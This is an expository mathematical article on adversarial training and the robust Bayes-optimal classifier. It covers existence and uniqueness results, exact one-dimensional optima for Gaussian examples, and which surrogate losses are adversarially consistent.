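# Adversarial training and the robust Bayes-optimal classifier: convergence and bias

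## What adversarial training minimises and what it is meant to approximate

Adversarial training is a method for fitting classifiers that stay accurate when someone tampers slightly with their inputs. It changes each training example, within fixed limits, in the way that most increases the current model's error, and then fits the model to the changed example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on unaltered images of handwritten digits. It read 99.2% of the digits in a standard test set correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack that could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

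Adversarial training is meant to approximate the classifier with the lowest possible error when an adversary can tamper with the inputs. This classifier can be defined exactly, but a trained model might not match it.

### Clean error and the Bayes classifier

In binary classification an input is a point $x$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$ (an image with $d$ pixel values, say) and its label is 0 or 1. Inputs and labels come from a probability distribution, and $\eta(x)$ stands for the probability that an input at $x$ has label 1. A classifier is then just a set $A$: points inside $A$ get label 1 and all other points get label 0. Its clean error is the probability of misclassifying an unperturbed example,

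$$R(A) = \int \big[(1-\eta(x))\,\mathbb{1}_A(x) + \eta(x)\,\mathbb{1}_{A^c}(x)\big]\, dP(x),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of inputs, $A^c$ is everything outside $A$, and $\mathbb{1}_A$ equals 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere.

Only one of the two terms applies at any given $x$: the error probability is $1-\eta(x)$ if the point is labelled 1 and $\eta(x)$ if it is labelled 0. Choosing the label with the smaller error probability at each point separately minimises the whole integral and gives $A = \{x : \eta(x) > 1/2\}$. This is the Bayes classifier, and no classifier has a lower clean error, although some mistakes are unavoidable wherever the two classes overlap. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022) point out in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* that the Bayes classifier need not be unique, because points where both labels are equally likely can go to either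 class without changing the clean error. They see this freedom as a possible source of fragile classifiers.

### The perturbation set and robust error

Now suppose an adversary, who knows the classifier and the true label, may change each input before it is classified. The perturbation set contains the changes the adversary may make. It is usually a ball, meaning all changes of size at most $\epsilon$, the budget, in some norm. The budget limits the change to each coordinate under the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the straight-line distance under the $\ell_2$ norm. Robust error is the probability that the classifier gets at least one allowed perturbation of a random example wrong.

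Write $A^\epsilon$ for the set of all points within $\epsilon$ of $A$. The adversary can defeat the classifier on a label-0 example exactly when the example lies in $A^\epsilon$, because from there a permitted move reaches $A$. The same holds for label-1 examples and $(A^c)^\epsilon$. So

$$R^\epsilon(A) = \int \big[(1-\eta(x))\,\mathbb{1}_{A^\epsilon}(x) + \eta(x)\,\mathbb{1}_{(A^c)^\epsilon}(x)\big]\, dP(x).$$

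Robust error differs from clean error only in that both regions have grown by $\epsilon$, so they now overlap in a band around the decision boundary. An example inside the band counts as an error whatever its label. Bungert and colleagues show that robust error equals clean error plus $\epsilon$ times a "nonlocal perimeter", which is the probability mass near the boundary that becomes misclassified under attack, divided by $\epsilon$. The perimeter term therefore penalises a classifier's boundary, more heavily where it runs through dense data.

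In this definition, the perturbed input keeps the label of the original, even if the perturbation moves it into a region where the other label is more likely. Under this convention, a classifier with no clean error can have positive robust error, and robust error can be zero only if the two classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart. Papers have used other conventions, which *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares.

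### The min-max objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues gave the training problem its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $S$ is the perturbation set and $L$ is a loss such as cross-entropy. The inner maximisation attacks a fixed network, and the outer minimisation trains a network against that attack. Optimising against the worst case goes back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s, as the paper acknowledges.

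In practice, training alternates between the two problems for each batch of examples. For each example, the program starts from a random point in the ball around the input and takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, projecting back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at these perturbed inputs and takes one ordinary descent step. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the group used seven inner steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on pixel values from 0 to 255.

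If $L$ counted errors and $\theta$ could express every possible classifier, the objective would be $R^\epsilon$. Adversarial training is supposed to approximate the minimiser of $R^\epsilon$, the robust Bayes classifier, which many papers call the adversarial Bayes classifier.

### Why the robust optimum cannot be found point by point

A two-point distribution from Bungert and colleagues shows the difficulty. Half of all examples sit at $-1$ with label 0, and half sit at $+1$ with label 1, so any threshold between them has zero clean error. With a budget of 1.5, the adversary can move the left-hand examples as far as 0.5 and the right-hand ones as far as $-0.5$, so both can reach the origin. No data fall at the origin, so its label doesn't affect clean error, but it does affect robust error. If the classifier labels the origin 1, the adversary can make it misclassify all the left-hand examples,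 and if it labels the origin 0, all the right-hand ones. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 50%.

In general, the label a classifier assigns to a point $x$ affects the robust loss of every example within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Comparing $\eta(x)$ with $1-\eta(x)$ is therefore not enough to choose the label, because the more likely label at $x$ may cause errors on a larger mass of neighbours with the opposite label. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) notes that many popular learning algorithms estimate $\eta$ because the estimate directly yields the Bayes classifier for clean error, whereas robust error requires reasoning about predictions across the whole input space.

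### Does a robust Bayes classifier exist?

Without the pointwise formula, it is not obvious that a best classifier exists. Robust error has a greatest lower bound, but a sequence of classifiers might approach it without any classifier attaining it. Robust error is also sensitive to sets of probability zero. If the data have a density, adding a single isolated point to $A$ leaves clean error unchanged but makes every label-0 example within $\epsilon$ of that point vulnerable to attack. Expanding a measurable set by $\epsilon$ can also produce a set too irregular for the integral above to be defined. Pydi and Jog say that neglecting such details has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical work.

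The answer is yes, under mild conditions, and several groups proved it at about the same time. Awasthi and colleagues treat closed balls of any norm in $\mathbb{R}^d$. They assume that at least one of the two classes has a density, and they work with the "universal" measurable sets, a family that growing by $\epsilon$ does not lead out of. Their proof takes a sequence of sets whose robust error approaches the lower bound, extracts a subsequence whose $\epsilon$-expansions settle down, and shows that the limiting set does no worse than the bound. (The extended version corrects two errors in the theorem statements of the paper published in 2021, so it is the one to rely on.)

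Pydi and Jog prove that an optimal robust classifier exists in $\mathbb{R}^d$ by analysing a game between an adversary and a player who picks the classifier. The adversary shifts the distribution of each class, moving no mass farther than $\epsilon$. They prove that the order of play does not matter, so the lowest achievable robust error equals the largest Bayes error that the adversary can force by shifting the two distributions. In the two-point example, the adversary moves both points to the origin, where the classes are indistinguishable and no classifier can have an error below 50%. For more general metric spaces, they prove that the two errors are equal but do not guarantee that an optimal classifier exists.

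Bungert and colleagues use open balls instead of closed ones, which avoids the measurability problem. Their theorem covers a wide range of metric spaces and applies to both smooth densities and finite datasets. For closed balls in $\mathbb{R}^d$, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) later removed the need for densities in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*.

A robust Bayes classifier may exist but not be unique. With a budget of 1.5 in the two-point example, a threshold at 0.6 is robust on the left-hand example but not on the right-hand one, so its robust error is 50%. Labelling everything 0 also gives a robust error of 50%. Both are therefore robust Bayes classifiers, although their clean errors are 0% and 50% respectively.

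### Four gaps between the trained model and the target

The loop that people actually run differs from the minimisation of $R^\epsilon$ in the loss, the data, the model and the search.

**The surrogate loss.** Gradient methods cannot minimise an error count, which is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary. Training instead fits a real-valued function $f$ whose sign gives the label (now written $y = \pm 1$), and minimises a decreasing function $\phi$ of the product $y f(x)$, such as the logistic or hinge loss. The adversarial surrogate risk is the expected worst case of this loss,

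$$R^\epsilon_\phi(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\|h\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(y f(x+h)\big)\Big].$$

Frank and Niles-Weed call a loss adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, every sequence of functions that drives $R^\epsilon_\phi$ to its minimum also drives robust error to its minimum. Many familiar losses are consistent for clean error but not adversarially consistent. The definition assumes exact minimisation over all measurable functions on the true distribution, so any failure must be due to the loss.

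Training replaces the population distribution with $n$ examples. A sufficiently flexible model can reach zero robust error on those examples whenever no two with opposite labels lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other, however badly the classes overlap in the population. Ruling this out may take an enormous number of examples. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a guarantee for classifiers fitted to finite data that requires $n$ to grow like $\epsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the dimension and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. With $C = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $d = 10$, that is $10^{20}$ examples, ignoring constants. The condition is only sufficient, and real data may well require fewer examples, but the dependence on dimension is hard to avoid in a result this general.

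A restricted model class, such as linear rules or networks of a given size, can express only some sets $A$, and the robust optimum may not be among them. In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn to classify clean images of handwritten digits accurately predicted the same digit for every input when trained adversarially. Larger networks trained successfully. Morris and colleagues recount a theoretical counterpart, in which Preetum Nakkiran constructed a problem where every linear classifier satisfies (robust error) + (clean error)$^\gamma \ge 1$ for some $\gamma > 0$, so the two errors cannot both be small. Nakkiran attributed this to the limited expressiveness of linear classifiers rather than to robustness itself.

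The inner search may not find the most harmful perturbation, so the loss that training reduces is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Training can therefore lower this bound by making harmful perturbations harder to find, without making the model robust. The outer step relies on Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at an exact inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. But the search may not find an exact maximiser, and the theorem also requires a continuously differentiable loss, which common network components do not provide. Mądry and colleagues concede both points and justify the method by experiment, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

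### What "converge" and "bias" mean

That steady fall relates to one sense of convergence, namely whether the weights approach a minimiser of the training objective as the number of optimisation steps grows, with the dataset and perturbation budget fixed. Even if they do, the trained classifier can still differ from the robust Bayes-optimal one because of the surrogate loss, the finite sample and the limited model class.

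A statistician would more naturally keep the budget fixed, let the number of examples grow, and ask whether the fitted classifier approaches the robust optimum of the population. Even if the robust error tends to its minimum, the classifiers themselves may keep alternating between two different optima, as they could in the two-point example.

In the remaining usage of "convergence", the budget $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. The question is then whether the robust Bayes classifier approaches the ordinary Bayes classifier, which does not involve a training algorithm. Morris and colleagues study this case and measure how far apart the two classifiers' decision regions can be at a given $\epsilon$.

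"Bias" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the distance between the trained model and the robust optimum, which is a training failure that a better loss, more data, a richer model or a stronger search might reduce. It can also mean the distance between the robust optimum and the ordinary Bayes classifier, which comes from the perturbation set and would remain in full even if training were perfect.

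Lowering robust error can raise clean error. In the earlier example with points at $-1$ and $+1$, suppose 60% of examples are at the left-hand point and the budget is raised to 2.5, so that each point is within reach of the other. Protecting the left-hand point now means giving label 0 to everything within 2.5 of it, including the right-hand point. This choice minimises robust error, and both robust and clean error are 40%. A training run that missed this optimum and kept a threshold at the origin would make no errors on clean data but would get every example wrong under attack.

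## Two classes on a line, where the robust optimum can be computed exactly

When each input is a single number, a classifier usually divides the line into a few intervals, and its robust error depends only on their endpoints. We still cannot choose labels one point at a time, but we can use calculus to find the endpoints that minimize robust error. For many distributions, this gives every robust Bayes classifier.

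### Conditions on the endpoints

Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the densities of label-0 and label-1 examples, each scaled by its class's share of the data, so that together they integrate to 1. Take a classifier that gives label 1 on the intervals $(a_i, b_i)$ and label 0 elsewhere, and suppose that every interval and every gap is longer than $2\epsilon$. Its robust error is then the mass of label-0 examples in or within $\epsilon$ of an interval, plus the mass of label-1 examples in or within $\epsilon$ of a gap:

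$$R^\epsilon(A) = \sum_i \int_{a_i-\epsilon}^{b_i+\epsilon} p_0(x)\,dx + \sum_i \int_{b_i-\epsilon}^{a_{i+1}+\epsilon} p_1(x)\,dx,$$

where the second sum runs over all gaps, including any unbounded ones at the ends. The requirement on lengths ensures that neither sum counts an example twice.

Now move a left endpoint $a$ a tiny distance to the right. Label-1 examples near $a+\epsilon$ come within the adversary's reach, and label-0 examples near $a-\epsilon$ escape it. At an optimum the loss and the gain must cancel, and the same argument applies to a right endpoint $b$:

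$$p_1(a+\epsilon) = p_0(a-\epsilon), \qquad p_0(b+\epsilon) = p_1(b-\epsilon).$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, both equations reduce to $p_0 = p_1$, which describes the boundary of the ordinary Bayes classifier.

These first-order conditions also hold at a local maximum of the robust error. Differentiating once more gives the second-order conditions, which rule out many of the false solutions:

$$p_1'(a+\epsilon) - p_0'(a-\epsilon) \ge 0, \qquad p_0'(b+\epsilon) - p_1'(b-\epsilon) \ge 0.$$

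García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derived the first-order conditions and used them to follow the boundary as the budget grows. Differentiating the condition for $a$ with respect to $\epsilon$ gives its speed,

$$\frac{da}{d\epsilon} = -\frac{p_1'(a+\epsilon) + p_0'(a-\epsilon)}{p_1'(a+\epsilon) - p_0'(a-\epsilon)}.$$

The denominator is the quantity in the second-order condition. At $\epsilon = 0$ the numerator is the slope of the total density, so the boundary at first moves towards sparser data, where the adversary can reach fewer examples. García Trillos and Murray proved that, under mild assumptions, solving this equation from the Bayes boundary gives a global optimum for all sufficiently small budgets. At larger budgets, intervals can merge or disappear, and their method does not cover those cases.

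### When short intervals do not matter

Using the endpoint conditions at every budget requires an optimal classifier whose intervals and gaps are all longer than $2\epsilon$. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proved that when the data lie on a line and have densities, any robust Bayes classifier can be changed into one of this form without raising its robust error.

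If a classifier predicts label 1 on an interval of length $2\epsilon$ or less, every point in the interval is within $\epsilon$ of an end, so the adversary can push any label-1 example out of it. The interval therefore protects no label-1 examples, and it may expose some label-0 examples to attack. An optimal classifier can contain such an interval only if the interval adds no robust error, and removing it then leaves the classifier optimal.

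Frank calls two robust Bayes classifiers equivalent up to degeneracy if every set between their intersection and their union is also optimal. One of her examples has data on $[-1, 1]$, with $p_0 = 1/5$ for $|x| \le 1/4$ and $p_1 = 3/5$ elsewhere. With a budget of $1/8$, labelling everything 1 is optimal and has a robust error of 10%. Relabelling any part of $[-1/8, 1/8]$ as 0 leaves the robust error unchanged, because the adversary can still cause an error on every label-0 example.

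The choice does affect clean error. Giving label 0 to the whole of $[-1/8, 1/8]$ lowers clean error from 10% to 5%. (Frank's paper puts the difference at close to 20 percentage points, which cannot be right, since label-0 examples make up only 10% of the data.)

This freedom depends on regions where one label is certain. Frank shows that if the data fill an interval and both labels are possible throughout it, one can freely relabel only the endpoints and points too far from the data to matter. Gaussian classes meet this condition.

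### Frank's procedure for finding every optimum

Once the short pieces are out of the way, the search is often finite. Frank's procedure has four steps:

1. Find all left and right endpoints that satisfy the first- and second-order conditions. If a density jumps, also include endpoints that lie exactly $\epsilon$ from the jump.
2. Form every classifier with these endpoints whose intervals and gaps are all longer than $2\epsilon$. Include the two constant classifiers, which label everything 0 or everything 1.
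3. Identify which of these classifiers would be equivalent up to degeneracy if they were optimal.
4. Compute the robust error of the classifiers that remain. Those with the lowest error represent all the robust Bayes classifiers.

The last step is needed because the endpoint conditions are local. They cover only small movements of a boundary, so a boundary can satisfy them even when removing it would be better.

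### Two Gaussian classes with equal variance

Suppose label-0 examples follow a Gaussian with mean $-m$ and label-1 examples a Gaussian with mean $m$, both with variance $s^2$. The classes make up shares $w_0$ and $w_1$ of the data. The condition for a left endpoint is then

$$w_1 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a+\epsilon-m)^2}{2s^2}\right) = w_0 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\epsilon+m)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

Taking logarithms cancels the squared terms in $a$, leaving

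$$a(\epsilon) = \frac{s^2 \log(w_0/w_1)}{2(m-\epsilon)}.$$

The second-order quantity at this point is a positive multiple of $m - \epsilon$, so the solution is admissible when $\epsilon < m$. The corresponding equation for a right endpoint also has one solution, but it always fails the second-order condition. That leaves three candidates: label 1 to the right of $a(\epsilon)$, label 1 everywhere, and label 0 everywhere.

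For $\epsilon < m$, the threshold at $a(\epsilon)$ has lower robust error than either constant classifier. This follows from integrating $p_1(x+\epsilon) - p_0(x-\epsilon)$ over each side of $a(\epsilon)$, since the difference is positive to the right and negative to the left.

The formula equals the ordinary Bayes threshold for classes with means $\pm(m-\epsilon)$. The adversary's best attack shifts each class by $\epsilon$ towards the other, so the robust optimum is the Bayes classifier for the shifted data.

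If the classes have equal weights, $\log(w_0/w_1) = 0$ and the threshold stays at the origin for every budget below $m$. Frank points out that there is then no tradeoff between robustness and accuracy, because the same classifier minimises both clean and robust error. Robust error still rises with the budget. With $m = s = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, it is 30.9%, compared with a clean error of 15.9%.

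Unequal weights move the threshold towards the rarer class. The table below gives the results for $m = s = 1$, with 70% of examples labelled 0 and 30% labelled 1.

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Robust optimum: threshold | Its robust error | Its clean error | Robust error of the ordinary Bayes threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.424 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 0.25 | 0.565 | 0.194 | 0.141 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.847 | 0.253 | 0.154 | 0.265 |
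| 0.75 | 1.695 | 0.296 | 0.229 | 0.346 |
| 1 | none (label 0 everywhere) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.434 |

At a budget of 0.5, the robust threshold is 0.847, twice the ordinary Bayes threshold of 0.424. Using it instead of the ordinary threshold lowers robust error by about 1.2 percentage points and raises clean error by about 1.6 points. Most of the increase in robust error is unavoidable, because even the best possible classifier's error rises from 0.139 to 0.253. At a budget of 0.25, ignoring the adversary and keeping the ordinary threshold adds at most 0.2 points to the optimal robust error.

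### Why the optimum becomes a constant answer

As $\epsilon$ approaches $m$ in the unequal case, the threshold goes to infinity and the region labelled 1 disappears. Beyond $m$ the formula still gives a number, but the second-order condition fails and only the constant classifiers remain as candidates for the optimum.

The reason is the same as in the two-point example. Once $\epsilon \ge m$, the adversary can make the classes indistinguishable by moving every label-0 example right by $m$ and every label-1 example left by $m$. Every classifier then has an error of at least the smaller class's share of the data. Always answering with the more common label achieves that error, because no perturbation changes a constant answer, so it is optimal for every $\epsilon \ge m$.

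With equal weights, the threshold stays at the origin up to $\epsilon = m$, where its robust error reaches 50%, the same as either constant classifier. Beyond that it does worse than they do, with a robust error of 69% when $m = s = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$. Its clean error in this example is 15.9% at every budget, so minimising robust error when $\epsilon > m$ means replacing a useful classifier with one that ignores its input.

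The tie between the constants means that the robust Bayes classifier is no longer unique, which affects whether training with common losses reaches it.

### A narrow class inside a wide one

Frank's next example keeps the Gaussian shape but gives both classes mean zero. Label-0 examples have the larger standard deviation, $\sigma_0 > \sigma_1$, and label-1 examples have the higher peak at the centre. The ordinary Bayes classifier labels a central interval 1 and both tails 0. The robust optimum has the same form, $(-b(\epsilon), b(\epsilon))$, with

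$$b(\epsilon) = \frac{(\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2)\,\epsilon + \sigma_0\sigma_1\sqrt{4\epsilon^2 + 2(\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2)\log\frac{w_1\sigma_0}{w_0\sigma_1}}}{\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2}.$$

With equal weights, $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_0 = 2$, the ordinary Bayes interval ends at 1.36. A budget of 0.5 moves the end to 2.35, so each endpoint shifts by almost twice the budget. Clean error rises from 33.9% to 38.9%. The robust optimum has a robust error of 45.5%, while keeping the ordinary interval would give 51.9%, which is worse than a constant answer.

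The interval grows because the narrow class's density, $p_1$, falls more steeply at the endpoint than $p_0$ does. The condition balances $p_1$ at a distance $\epsilon$ inside the endpoint against $p_0$ at a distance $\epsilon$ outside it. Since $p_1$ rises a lot over the inward step and $p_0$ falls only a little over the outward one, the endpoint must move outwards to restore the balance.

Here the optimum never becomes constant, however large the budget. Far enough from the centre, the wide class is more likely than the narrow one even after the adversary shifts both by $\epsilon$, so labelling the distant tails 0 always does better than a constant answer. The gain approaches zero as the budget grows.

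If the means differ as well, the two endpoints can move by very different amounts. García Trillos and Murray consider two equal-sized classes, where label 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and label 0 has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The ordinary Bayes classifier assigns label 1 between $-2.57$ and $1.24$. For a budget of 0.5, solving the endpoint conditions gives new endpoints of about $-3.92$ and $1.68$. The left endpoint lies where both classes are sparse, so moving it by 1.35 changes the predicted label of few examples.

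### A boundary that vanishes suddenly

In the unequal-weight Gaussian case, the optimum approaches a constant gradually. Another of Frank's examples shows an abrupt change. The data lie on $[-1, 1]$, with

$$p_0(x) = \tfrac{1}{6}(1+x), \qquad p_1(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}(1-x).$$

Label-1 examples make up two thirds of the data and are most common on the left. The ordinary Bayes classifier assigns label 1 to every point below $1/3$.

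The only endpoint that passes both conditions is a right endpoint at $b(\epsilon) = (1+\epsilon)/3$, and the resulting classifier has robust error $\frac{2}{9}(1+\epsilon)^2$. Labelling everything 1 has robust error $1/3$ at every budget. The two are equal when $(1+\epsilon)^2 = 3/2$, that is, at

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{3/2} - 1 \approx 0.225.$$

The unique optimum, up to degeneracy, is the threshold classifier below this budget and the constant classifier above it. At this budget, the threshold has moved only from 0.333 to 0.408, and its clean error has risen from 22.2% to 22.4%. Clean error then jumps to 33.3% when the optimum switches to the constant classifier, although the lowest achievable robust error changes continuously.

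The threshold still satisfies both endpoint conditions after the jump: the first-order condition holds, and the second-order quantity stays at $1/2$ throughout. It remains a local minimum, so small adjustments to the threshold cannot lead to the better, constant classifier. The differential equation of García Trillos and Murray would also keep following the old threshold after it stops being optimal. Only the last step of Frank's procedure, which compares robust errors, detects the change.

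In well-behaved cases, jumps of this kind can only simplify the classifier. If the data fill an interval and both labels are possible throughout it, Frank proves that neither the number of intervals with label 1 nor the number with label 0 can increase with the budget, counting only intervals within the adversary's reach of the data. Once a constant classifier is the only optimum in such a case, a threshold classifier cannot become optimal again at a larger budget.

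### How far the boundary can move

In most of Frank's examples, every boundary point of the robust optimum lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary point of the ordinary Bayes classifier. If this holds, both classifiers have $M$ intervals, and neither density exceeds $K$, then the robust optimum's clean error is at most $4\epsilon MK$ above the minimum. This bound can be very loose. For the 70/30 Gaussian classes at a budget of 0.5, it is 56 percentage points, while the actual increase is 1.6 points.

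Frank proves that boundary points stay within $\epsilon$ in two situations, up to degeneracy. In one, the inputs are spread uniformly over an interval, and $\eta$, the probability of label 1, is continuous and equals $1/2$ at only finitely many points. The condition at a left endpoint $a$ then becomes $\eta(a+\epsilon) = 1 - \eta(a-\epsilon)$. If $\eta$ is above $1/2$ at one of these two points, it is below $1/2$ at the other, so it crosses $1/2$ between them.

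In the other situation, the label is certain at every point, and the inputs have a continuous, positive density on an interval. An endpoint farther than $\epsilon$ from the true class boundary would have only one class within $\epsilon$ of it, so one side of the first-order condition would be zero and the other positive. Such an endpoint could not be optimal.

A third result covers more distributions but guarantees less. Suppose the densities are equal at $z$, and one rises while the other falls on $[z-r, z+r]$. Then for any budget $\epsilon \le r/2$, the first-order conditions have solutions within $\epsilon$ of $z$. Those solutions need not be endpoints of the robust optimum, as the vanishing threshold above shows.

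Frank applies this result to Gaussian classes with equal variances and unequal weights and concludes that the boundary moves by at most $\epsilon$. This conclusion depends on the result's limit on the budget. In the 70/30 example, $z$ is 0.424 and $p_1$ peaks at 1, so the result covers budgets only up to 0.288. By the exact formula, the threshold moves by $\epsilon z/(m-\epsilon)$, which exceeds $\epsilon$ once the budget passes $m - z$, or 0.576. At a budget of 0.6, the threshold has moved by 0.635 and is still optimal, with a robust error of 27.4% against 30% for the better constant classifier.

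When a narrow class sits inside a wide one, the movement exceeds $\epsilon$ at every budget. Frank's formula implies that each endpoint moves by at least

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2}\,\epsilon.$$

With equal weights and standard deviations of 1.1 and 1, the boundary moves by more than ten times the budget $\epsilon$. So no general theorem can guarantee that the boundary moves by at most $\epsilon$, even for smooth, one-dimensional densities. Morris and colleagues bound the movement by a constant times $\epsilon$ when the Bayes boundary is smooth enough, in any dimension, but the constant depends on the distribution and they do not give its value.

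Which distributions keep the boundary within $\epsilon$ is still an open problem. Frank observes that when the two classes have unequal shares of the data, the optimum is often non-unique at only a few budgets, as in the example with the jump, but she has no general explanation. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024), she writes that one would hope for uniqueness at small budgets whenever the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique and the densities are regular enough, but she knew of no general result of this kind. Some regularity is necessary, because she has an example with a jump in $\eta$ where the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique but the robust one is not unique at any positive budget.

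The method does not carry over directly to higher dimensions. The differentiation is valid on a line because some optimal classifier always has boundary points more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Frank notes that the corresponding statement is false in higher dimensions, where Bungert and colleagues constructed a distribution for which every robust Bayes classifier has a boundary too irregular for the argument. Known techniques can find a robust optimum for some higher-dimensional distributions, but whether they can find all of them is an open question.

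## Losses that stand in for the error count, and when they miss the robust optimum

The optima on the line minimise robust error directly, whereas training minimises the adversarial surrogate risk. With a convex loss, such as the hinge or logistic loss, a model can come arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk and still have a robust error far above the optimum. This happens only for some distributions, roughly those where the adversary can make the two labels exactly equally likely on a sizeable share of the data.

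### What a loss has to do at each point

Let $f$ give each input a score, and predict label 1 where the score is positive and label 0 elsewhere. A label-1 example with score $\alpha$ costs $\phi(\alpha)$, and a label-0 example with the same score costs $\phi(-\alpha)$. At a point where label 1 has probability $\eta$, the expected cost is

$$C_\phi(\eta,\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha),$$

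and $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ stands for its lowest value over all scores.

Without an adversary, a learner can choose the best score at each point separately. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent for clean error exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. The hinge loss $\max(1-\alpha, 0)$ and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$ both meet this condition. With such a loss, the best scores are positive where $\eta > 1/2$ and negative where $\eta < 1/2$. Where $\eta = 1/2$, a score of zero is optimal, and a tiny change in the score can flip the predicted label. Either label is wrong half the time at such a point, so the flip doesn't affect clean error, but it can affect robust error because an adversary can exploit any disagreement between the labels of nearby points.

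### A sequence that gets every example wrong

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed give a version of their counterexample in which both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius $R$, centred at the origin, and each makes up half the data. The budget is $\epsilon = 2R$, so the adversary can move any example to any point of the ball. Consider the functions

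$$f_n(x) = \begin{cases} \;\;\,1/n & \text{if } x = 0,\\ -1/n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

1. *Their robust error is 1.* The adversary moves each label-0 example to the centre, where the prediction is 1, and each label-1 example to any other point, where the prediction is 0. Every example is wrong, for every $n$.
2. *The lowest possible robust error is 1/2.* The two classes have the same distribution, so no classifier can be right more than half the time even on clean data. A constant classifier achieves 1/2, since no perturbation changes its answer.
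3. *Their surrogate risk tends to $\phi(0)$.* Under the worst perturbation, every example has a score of size $1/n$ on the wrong side, which costs $\phi(-1/n)$. As $n$ grows, this approaches $\phi(0)$.
4. *The lowest possible surrogate risk is $\phi(0)$.* An attack can only raise the risk, so it is at least $C^*_\phi(1/2)$, the lowest average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$. For a convex loss this average is never below the value at the midpoint, $\phi(0)$. The function that is zero everywhere attains it.

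So the surrogate risk approaches its minimum along the sequence, while the robust error stays at its worst possible value. With the hinge loss and $n = 100$, the surrogate risk is 1.01, which is 1% above the minimum of 1, yet the adversary can make the classifier misclassify every example.

The zero function labels everything 0, which makes it a robust Bayes classifier, so comparing exact minimisers of the two risks would reveal no problem here. Frank and Niles-Weed show that such a comparison is enough to establish consistency for clean error. It is not enough under attack, because robust error can jump from 1/2 to 1 between the minimiser and functions arbitrarily close to it, and training only gets close to the minimiser.

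The isolated point at the centre isn't essential, because linear functions with very small weights fail in the same way. One example is $f_n(x) = x_1/n$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate, with perturbations in the $\ell_2$ norm. From anywhere in the ball, the adversary can reach points with either sign of $x_1$, so the robust error is again 1. No reachable score exceeds $3R/n$ in absolute value, so the surrogate risk again tends to $\phi(0)$.

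### Which losses work for every distribution

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that the equality in step 4 is the only obstacle. They assume that $\phi$ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and that it tends to zero for large scores. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

$$\inf_\alpha \tfrac12\big[\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big] < \phi(0).$$

The left-hand side is $C^*_\phi(1/2)$, the lowest expected loss at a point where both labels are equally likely. The inequality means that some nonzero score, which predicts one of the labels, must give a lower expected loss there than a score of zero.

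For the hinge loss, the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is 1 for every score $\alpha$ between $-1$ and 1 and larger outside that range. The minimum is therefore $\phi(0) = 1$, so the condition fails. The $\rho$-margin loss, $\min(1, \max(1-\alpha/\rho, 0))$, equals 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 at $\rho$ and stays there. At $\alpha = \rho$, the loss is 0 for one label and 1 for the other. The average is 1/2, which is less than $\phi(0) = 1$, so the condition holds.

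| Loss | $\phi(\alpha)$ | $\phi(0)$ | Lowest average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ | Adversarially consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(1-\alpha,0)$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | $1/(1+e^{\alpha-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| $\rho$-margin | $\min(1,\max(1-\alpha/\rho,0))$ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

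A nonconvex loss can still fail to be consistent, and the ordinary sigmoid is an example. Its losses for the two labels always add up to 1, so when the labels are equally likely, every score, including zero, gives the same expected loss. Shifting the curve to the right raises the loss at a score of zero and removes the problem. The theorem confirms a conjecture by Meunier and colleagues that a family of such shifted losses is consistent.

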